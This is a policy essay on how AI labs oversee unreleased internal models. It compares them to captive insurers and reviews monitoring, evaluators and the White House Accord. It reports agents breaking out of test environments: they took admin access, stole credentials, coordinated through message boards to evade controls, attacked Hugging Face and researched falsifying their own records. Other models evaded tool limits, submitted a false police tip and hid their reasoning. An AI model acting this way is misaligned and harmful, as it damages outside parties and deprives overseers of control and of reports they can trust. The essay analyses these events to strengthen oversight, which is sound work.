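OpenAI finally began investigating after an alert about attacks on its own systems. On 19 July, agents in the test gained full control of a machine in the company's research environment and moved from there to other machines.

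In a separate run that day, agents built on a different internal-only model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. They obtained credentials for several sensitive services, including the one that stores OpenAI's secrets, such as passwords and keys. They also changed the company's cloud set-up in a way that may have opened a small part of its internal systems to internet traffic.

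OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the Hugging Face attack, and it later paused other work and added new controls.

These losses were OpenAI's own, and a company has more reason to prevent its own losses than anyone else's. OpenAI's monitoring raised several alarms about its internal systems that summer, but the company learned of a break-in at another firm only when that firm announced it.

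The account of 19 July also comes from OpenAI alone. The outside investigation covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI chose that period and excluded the incidents in training and its own response. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage other labs from inviting investigators in.

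### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic has disclosed two groups of cases. The more serious ones came from cybersecurity tests in which the company told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected it. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all of these tests. Such cases seem very rare among Anthropic's transcripts, although a scan can find only what its designers know to look for.

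Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the milder group of cases. In these, Claude ran commands on somebody else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

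Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that new monitoring tools work. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and did not publish how many incidents there were or how often they occurred.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model, was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as though it might have information about a killing (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The harm was small, but it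 fell on people who had no dealings with Anthropic.

### Tests and everyday work

The break-ins at both companies happened during tests, but the exemption matters most for systems that labs use for real work. Despite the title of Anthropic's report, most of its cases came from a transcript review that began with cybersecurity evaluations. The company had only started reviewing its everyday internal use when it published the report. The best evidence on agents acting outside the lab is therefore only indirect evidence about internal deployment.

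Agents may be less dangerous in everyday work than in tests. Few engineers ask an agent to hack something, and a lab has less reason to switch off safeguards for routine jobs than for tests. The impossible tasks also gave OpenAI's agents an unusual incentive to cheat.

But some of the behaviour began with ordinary requests. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried to get past OpenAI's controls and reach the internet, but failed. A few days later another agent that couldn't open a protein database it needed left a note asking other agents for the file. The message boards grew out of notes like that one. Engineers routinely run into missing files and broken links. An agent doing real work may also start with more access than one being tested.

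The distinction matters for writing rules because a duty that began only when staff started using a model for their work might have missed the July test, although a few OpenAI researchers were already using the same model. Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage either way.

### Theft of the model

A thief who copied an internal model's weights could run it anywhere, without the lab's monitoring or any safeguards added for the public. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among the possible thieves, and note that they might also steal a lab's training methods. They do not analyse the risk of theft in depth.

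The events of 19 July give this worry some support. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's secrets and may have exposed internal systems to the internet, though they were not trying to help a thief. An agent with enough access can weaken the security that protects the model it runs on.

Copying a model by distillation, on the other hand, is well documented. A company sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. Early evidence suggests that Anthropic's new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent. A lab that keeps a model in-house avoids the problem because there are no customer accounts to abuse.

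### Flaws passed on to public models

Because internal models help build their successors, a flaw in one could later reach the public in a different model. This would be hard to trace, and none of the incidents above is a clear example.

A risk update that Anthropic published in April 2026 suggests that models used inside a lab have the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic said that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and one of the dangers it considered was a model "altering the results of AI safety research". It did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of its own, but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but they do not establish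 how often it happens.

OpenAI's incident is a partial example of a flaw carrying over from one stage to the next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings during one training run, and OpenAI found that its training may have reinforced this. Agents that had trained while the first message boards existed then set up a new one in the July test. When OpenAI shut down the research model, it also stopped work on models derived from it.

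The other internal-only model, which regained administrator access on 19 July, belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing as its next model. OpenAI stresses that the two had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That is a fair reason to expect them to behave differently, but it also means that the public's protection depended on how well OpenAI did the post-training.

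#### The loss-of-control scenario

The first of Stix and colleagues' two threat scenarios involves a "scheming" AI system, which they define as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. A lab uses the system for AI R&D without knowing that it is scheming. The system gains access to computing power, code and perhaps the lab's safety research, and nobody detects what it is doing. It could then influence its successors, and the lab would be relying on the same system to find the problem.

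The Hugging Face agents did some of what this scenario requires. They coordinated against their developer's restrictions, took administrator control and researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the agents seem to have lacked the long-term goal that the scenario also requires. They were trying to get a passing score on a test, and the evidence does not suggest a plan beyond that.

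One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. One reason to doubt the scenario was that agents might not work together to get around controls their developer was relying on. In this incident they did, which makes the scenario more plausible. The case that agents would scheme still rests mostly on argument, but agents can do harm without scheming, as they did to Hugging Face.

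### Speed and power

In the second scenario from Stix and colleagues, a lab automates its own research. It could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and each improvement would speed up the next. If this "intelligence explosion" happened in-house, the company could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues argue that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

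The scenario depends on a lab keeping its best systems private. Suppose two labs are equally advanced until one trains an internal model that doubles its pace. If it keeps the model to itself for a year, it makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace while its rival makes one, so it finishes 12 months ahead. If it releases the model after two months and the rival benefits just as much, its lead stays at two months.

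The speed in the example matches METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI's help with research was probably the main cause. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's lead over its own customers averaged about two months, which is closer to the second case than the first.

But release doesn't always give outsiders the same benefit. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing frontier models, for example with building training infrastructure. It did this because recent models could accelerate their own development, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2026). Users could not see when the limits applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics objected to deliberately weakening answers without telling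 users. The share is small because few customers build frontier models, but those customers are the ones who could have kept up with Anthropic.

So far, only argument supports the claim that a lab whose internal AI speeds up its research could end up damaging democracy. Several labs are competing closely, which limits what any of them could do alone, and a lead in AI research does not automatically bring political power. But outsiders might struggle to tell whether a lab was pulling far ahead with internal-only systems.

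### Models that staff consider too dangerous to release

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that some employees at the two companies thought certain models should never be released, and that many no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

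Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. Under one version of that idea, outsiders would benefit from products in areas such as science and mathematics without getting the models behind them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

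The sources were anonymous, and their number is weak evidence of how many employees agree with them. But they know the models first-hand, and in the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that the problem exists.

If labs release only the models they trust, the models they keep internal will increasingly be ones that their own developers consider dangerous. Rules triggered by release would then cover the safer models and miss the more dangerous ones. This is less of a problem with captive insurers, because a firm doesn't normally choose its captive's risks based on which would be unsafe for the public.

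### Is internal use still safer than release?

There is a good case that the risks of internal-only AI stay inside the lab. The lab knows who its employees are and can dismiss them, it controls the computers, and the system has no hostile customers.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would use a model for something terrible. A public model with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a lab with 2,000 staff would have an expected 0.002. Employees differ from the public, and a malicious insider could do more damage with deeper access, but the gap is so wide that keeping a model internal almost certainly reduces the risk of deliberate misuse. The distillation campaigns also support this conclusion.

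Knowing who the users are helps much less when the agent itself causes the harm. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. In such cases the number of agents matters, and the July experiments launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something, it will happen about 20 times. Once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can also spread to hundreds of others.

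Labs have had mixed results in containing their models. OpenAI's controls failed several times in three months. Anthropic did better with tests run inside its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests of unreleased models found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside systems. The models used some set-up errors but compromised nothing outside the sandbox. Good containment therefore seems achievable, though this evidence comes from the company that built the sandbox, and the Anthropic tests that went wrong had been set up by someone else.

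Internal use can also be less safe because it lacks protections that customers get. In July, OpenAI was running its own agents without the guardrails it uses in its public products, which it says would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A test of a model's full abilities may require a model that doesn't refuse to hack, but a separate monitor, like those OpenAI had already built for its customers' agents, could still watch the agents and stop the run.

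## Who checks internal-only systems now?

Labs mostly check their own systems. The law requires some of them to submit reports, but each lab decides when its staff may start using a new model, which tests the model must pass first, and when to stop using it. Outsiders have seen more of this work, particularly at Anthropic, since the break-ins of summer 2026, but they can't overrule a lab.

### OpenAI

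OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 and is due for revision. If a model reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

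The framework did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in in July, and OpenAI has changed its procedures several times since. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its monitoring had focused on staff use and the largest training runs, and had missed some other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

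In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. In June, by contrast, staff let the cybersecurity test continue after an alert. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

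OpenAI was still moving work to the new controls in September when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate. In the meantime, it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue.

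By 18 November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before each move to the next stage, so a model is now reviewed before staff start using it. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

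The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. Under the August procedure, an agent that did something suspicious without triggering an automatic stop might continue for about an hour, with 30 minutes before the alert and another 30 while staff investigated. That would probably still have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which lasted many hours, if the monitors had detected it.

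OpenAI also monitors models after its staff start using them. In July, it said it had added safeguards, including a new monitor, to a model built for long tasks before returning it to internal use. The company replayed situations in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend. The new monitor caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. This is quick, but the user, who wants the task finished, makes the first decision about whether to continue.

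### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main published check is its risk report, in which it assesses how dangerous its models are. It published reports in February and August 2026. The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so the check did not depend on a release. Any model added after that date would be assessed only in a later report or update.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, so an internal-only model could take Anthropic past it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It has also announced a 14-day waiting period for new models. Nolan (2026)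 reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had halted part of its training in early September.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to cover some internal use. The company already reviewed safety cases before external launches, and it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach a critical capability level for machine learning R&D. Like "extensively" in California's law, "large-scale" could exclude use by a small team, even though a small team can do a great deal with a capable model.

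| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a check | A move from research to staff use, or a Critical capability during development | A periodic risk report, or observed or expected acceleration of AI research | Large-scale internal use of a model at a critical level for machine learning R&D |
| Who decides | Company leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | The company, with METR reviewing some of its conclusions afterwards | The company's own governance bodies |
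| What the lab publishes | Its policies and accounts of some incidents and pauses | Redacted risk reports | Its framework and safety results for released models |

Many labs also promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before they have suitable safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this commitment. In principle, it protects people from internal models as well as public ones. But the lab writes the conditions, runs most of the tests and judges the results, much as a bank does with its own risk model.

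### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

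*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR therefore relied largely on data from Anthropic.

The main measure was the AECI, the index that Brinton used to estimate the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. METR compared the trend in scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the trend since, and found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

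Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Progress on less clearly defined work could be quite different.

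METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

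Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. The reason is credible, because rivals would value a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research. But the same reason could justify withholding much of the evidence on any lab's use of AI for AI R&D.

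METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material, which makes the redactions less damaging. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR noted that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

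### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but found serious problems with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated R&D in any key field. Going by the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

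The lack of public reports about what an internal-only system can do means very little, because nobody outside the lab can use it. The reviewers would have to rely more on the lab's own tests and surveys, which were the weak part of the February report.

On 20 October, METR published a review of a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence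 suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing may not hold for long. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, every improvement weakens the conclusion, and METR's other work suggests that models are improving about twice as fast as before.

The November assessment came with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

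According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version of Anthropic's August report described a large speed-up from AI, but one of less than double. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

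The public statement may have been true, but it concealed how close the company thought it was to the threshold. METR could point this out only because it had seen both versions. This is good evidence that giving outsiders access can improve what the public learns, although the correction came almost three months after the report.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to having them and called on governments to require the same of other frontier labs. They would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

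Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Boero counted six METR evaluators (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who can watch models being trained, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Working inside the company should help evaluators notice models that summaries and scheduled reports leave out. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what information evaluators should get. "Employee-like" access is also a loose description, since employees of the same company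 can have very different access.

Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. In the November assessment, however, Anthropic could remove the evidence behind them from the published report. METR could state its main judgements about risk, but readers had to accept some of them without seeing the reasons.

An evaluator can refuse to endorse a lab's conclusion, as METR nearly did in May. The role Amodei described does not include approving a training run or stopping staff from using a model. If METR found a serious danger, it could warn Anthropic and publish its view, but Anthropic would still decide what to do.

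METR took no payment for its assessment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. No such funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough not to depend on a single client, but it still has a business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

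Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

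METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the first charge. METR found weak analysis, a miscounted survey and an unhelpfully worded claim about acceleration, none of which the company would have wanted to publicize. But the point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Even supervisors with that protection can miss what a bank doesn't show them, as they did at JPMorgan.

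Evaluators may also not know how to answer the questions they are given. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and the state of the science. For example, if a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour during the test may reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

### The White House Accord

The US government has mostly left oversight of internal-only systems to the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and one page long, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by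 company boards. It also refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations.

The White House set deadlines for some of these measures on 3 December. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" here means a company's procedures for managing its own risks, not necessarily controls on internal AI systems.

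The accord's layers of control apply to companies rather than individual product launches, so they could cover internal use. An auditor who examines how a lab manages risk might well ask about the models its staff use. But Basu's account mentions no specific duty for unreleased models, and an auditor could satisfy a general requirement by looking only at products. The January standards will probably matter more than the accord's wording. They could, for instance, require a list of every model in use, or let each company decide what its auditor examines.

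The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the December deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure. Those risks could still push companies to comply, since they want the government's goodwill and would like to avoid tougher laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

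Federal officials also run a voluntary review process for new models, but the government had not published its details when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it in August. Without them, the public can't tell whether the process covers models that a lab doesn't plan to release.

### What an outsider can confirm

Outsiders can confirm that the labs have procedures for internal use and can hold the labs to the published wording, but confirming that the procedures work is much harder. For example, the 35-second halt is OpenAI's own figure. To verify it, someone would have to order a stop without warning and time it, preferably during a run that staff were reluctant to interrupt. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents.

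The evidence on the pace of research is somewhat better. METR worked from internal data, and outsiders can compare its estimate with the scores of models that Anthropic later releases. If the pace has doubled, the public models should improve quickly too. But this comparison is possible only after a delay, and it fails if the lab never releases a model or deliberately weakens it before release.

The public still has only the companies' word for many basic facts, including how many internal-only systems a lab is running, what permissions they have, and how often staff override a monitor. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a lab has ever rejected a model in a review before staff use. A lab could publish such figures without revealing how it trains its models, so protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding them than it was for withholding METR's evidence on acceleration.

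Embedded evaluators could verify some of these facts at Anthropic, but the public would learn nothing from this about conditions at another lab. The evaluators also can't yet be sure of recognising a dangerous model, as METR admitted in October. For the worst risks, the company's claims and the evaluator's best guess may both rest on the same incomplete tests.

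## How well does the comparison with captive insurers fit AI labs?

A frontier lab that uses an unreleased model internally resembles a manufacturer that insures its own factories through a captive. Each supplies itself, keeps the details confidential and has no outside customer who might complain. The comparison explains fairly well how light rules for in-house activity go wrong. It is a poorer guide to what the rules for labs should require, mainly because a captive's obligations are financial, while money often can't repair the harm an AI system could cause.

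A lab could also own a captive in the ordinary sense. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed setting one up, but Reuters could not verify the report (Insurance Journal, 2025). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) predicts that if the law made AI developers carry liability insurance, the largest firms would use their own captives, which would do "little or nothing" to correct their owners' incentives. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which might gain from a ban on captives, but the prediction follows from the fact that premiums paid to a captive stay within the corporate group.

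Trout's article seems to be the only published work that links captives with frontier labs, and it is about captives that labs might own. The idea that an internal-only system resembles a captive is an inference from the history of captives rather than a published finding. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes measures of AI risk that draw on financial regulation, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) likens companies that rent out computing power to banks. Kwon and Casper cite banking, nuclear power and drug regulation as precedents, but not captives.

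| | Captive insurer | Internal-only AI system | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Parent company | Frontier lab | Inference |
| In-house unit | Insurance subsidiary | Model with its tools and permissions | Inference |
| Outsiders at risk | People the parent injures; policyholders, if the parent is a life insurer | Firms whose computers agents can reach, users of later models, the wider public | Inference |
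| Regulator | Insurance supervisor that licenses the captive | State offices that receive reports, and perhaps the EU's AI Office | Inference |
| Checkpoint | Licence and approved plan before any cover | The lab's own review before staff use | Inference, though Kwon and Casper describe the lack of a natural checkpoint |
| Unit of measurement | Money, as reserves and capital | None agreed | *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes some |
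| Businesses that can see inside | Fronting insurers, reinsurers, banks | Cloud companies and chip suppliers, in part | *Governing Through the Cloud*, for cloud companies and banks |

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and investigated shadow insurance in 2013, will also oversee large frontier AI developers once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Where the comparison holds

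Regulators regulate pure captives lightly because they expect any losses to stay within the parent company. When The New York Times compared captives to shadow banking, Vermont's captive regulator, David Provost, replied that "the policyholder is protected, which is the key", PropertyCasualty360 reported.

That defence is sound as long as the policyholder is the one who would bear the loss. An internal-only AI system would easily pass the same test because it has no outside customers to protect, but the test would leave out bystanders such as Hugging Face. Regulators of both captives and labs need to ask who bears the loss, since it may not be the customer.

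The share of a loss that a lab would bear depends on the size of the loss. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for prospective shareholders. Paying for $1 billion of damage, one of the thresholds for a catastrophe in California's law, would take less than 1% of that. If a disaster cost $5 trillion, the $131 billion would cover 2.6% of it. Anthropic's owners would also lose the value of the company, so their incentive to prevent the disaster is stronger than that figure implies, but by Shavell's reasoning it could still fall well short of society's. Victims might also have to compete for the money with Anthropic's suppliers, to which it has promised roughly $800 billion for computing power.

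The captive rules also get stricter as more outsiders depend on the insurer, and similar tiers make sense for AI. The lightest rules would apply to a model that a few researchers use on an isolated network. Stricter rules would apply to a model with internet access or one that generates training data for a public product, even if nobody outside the lab uses the model itself.

The risk from an internal AI system could also rise very quickly. A captive insurer in Vermont needs approval for a material change to its plan, while an engineer can connect an AI agent to the internet in minutes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July without anyone's permission.

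The third similarity is self-assessment, for which the evidence is much better in finance than in AI. Several groups of economists found that banks understated their own risks when doing so saved them capital. For labs there are only scattered examples, such as the gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* expects the same problem with its own proposals. It says the "most structurally important failure mode" is the labs' incentive to improve their scores without reducing the underlying risk.

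Researchers caught the banks by comparing their estimates with actual defaults and trading losses. There are no catastrophes caused by AI to compare with a lab's estimates. A lab could therefore underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for years without any outsider being able to show it.

Finally, companies shift activity towards lighter rules. Life insurers moved liabilities to captives and then to Bermuda, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that uneven adoption of AI rules would create similar havens. It argues that agreement between the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter this. But data centres and research teams are harder to move than an insurer's legal home. It is easier for a lab to keep a model in-house, which avoids the duties that begin with release.

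No lab is known to have kept a model internal to escape a rule. The staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who discussed reserving models for internal use were worried about safety, and labs also have commercial reasons to hold models back. But the effect on oversight is the same whatever the motive. Duties that begin at a capability milestone create a related danger. Labs may race to pass the milestone before the rules tighten, or hide that they have passed it, which is easier when nobody outside the lab can use the model.

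### Where it breaks down

If a captive insurer runs short of money, someone can in principle make up the shortfall, but money cannot repair every loss an AI lab might cause. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A financial reserve is no use against extinction, and not much use once a thief has copied a model's weights.

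This difference matters when the harm is extreme. A court could order a company to pay for most of the harm that lab agents have done so far, such as the clean-up after the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator could use financial tools for those incidents and still need something quite different for the worst cases.

Even where money would help, somebody has to estimate how much is needed. Trout looked at how insurers had priced nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics. Insurers did fairly well when they knew what kind of event to expect, even if they were unsure of the odds, and nuclear cover, for instance, has been profitable. They did badly when they had not thought of the event, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns. It helps that people have at least identified loss of control over an AI system as a danger, but the July break-in suggests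 that agents will also do things nobody has anticipated.

**AI risk has no agreed unit.** A supervisor can tell a captive insurer to hold another £1 million in capital, but nobody can specify in the same way how much safety a lab needs. The available numbers are computing power, which is an input, and benchmark scores, which measure ability rather than risk. A model with a high score might be safer than a weaker one if its developer has contained it better.

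*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests standardised factor tables to stop labs from gaming their risk measures, much as the Basel Committee's standard formula limits what a bank can gain from using its own model. Choosing the factors is difficult because internal-only AI systems have no record comparable to the decades of defaults that bank supervisors can draw on.

Estimates of the expected loss from shadow insurance differed widely even though all were in dollars. But because the estimates shared a unit, critics could trace most of the gap to how the researchers had counted failed insurers. Two experts who disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer have no comparable way to find out which assumption they disagree on.

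A captive is a company with its own licence, directors, accounts and capital, so a supervisor can inspect its accounts and withdraw its licence. The Vermont rule against lending out the minimum capital works because the money has to be in either the captive or another company. An internal model is not a company and has no accounts of its own. It may share most of its training with a public product, run as thousands of copies at once, or be trained further into next month's model.

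Legal separation sometimes meant little in practice for captives too, since parents could fund them with promises, and PHL Variable's two captives went into rehabilitation alongside it. Even so, a lab's internal system seems closer in this respect to the risk model at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which was also part of the company that used it, than to a captive. Supervisors made banks responsible for such models and expected them to keep an inventory. The equivalent for AI is to place the duties on the lab and require it to list its systems.

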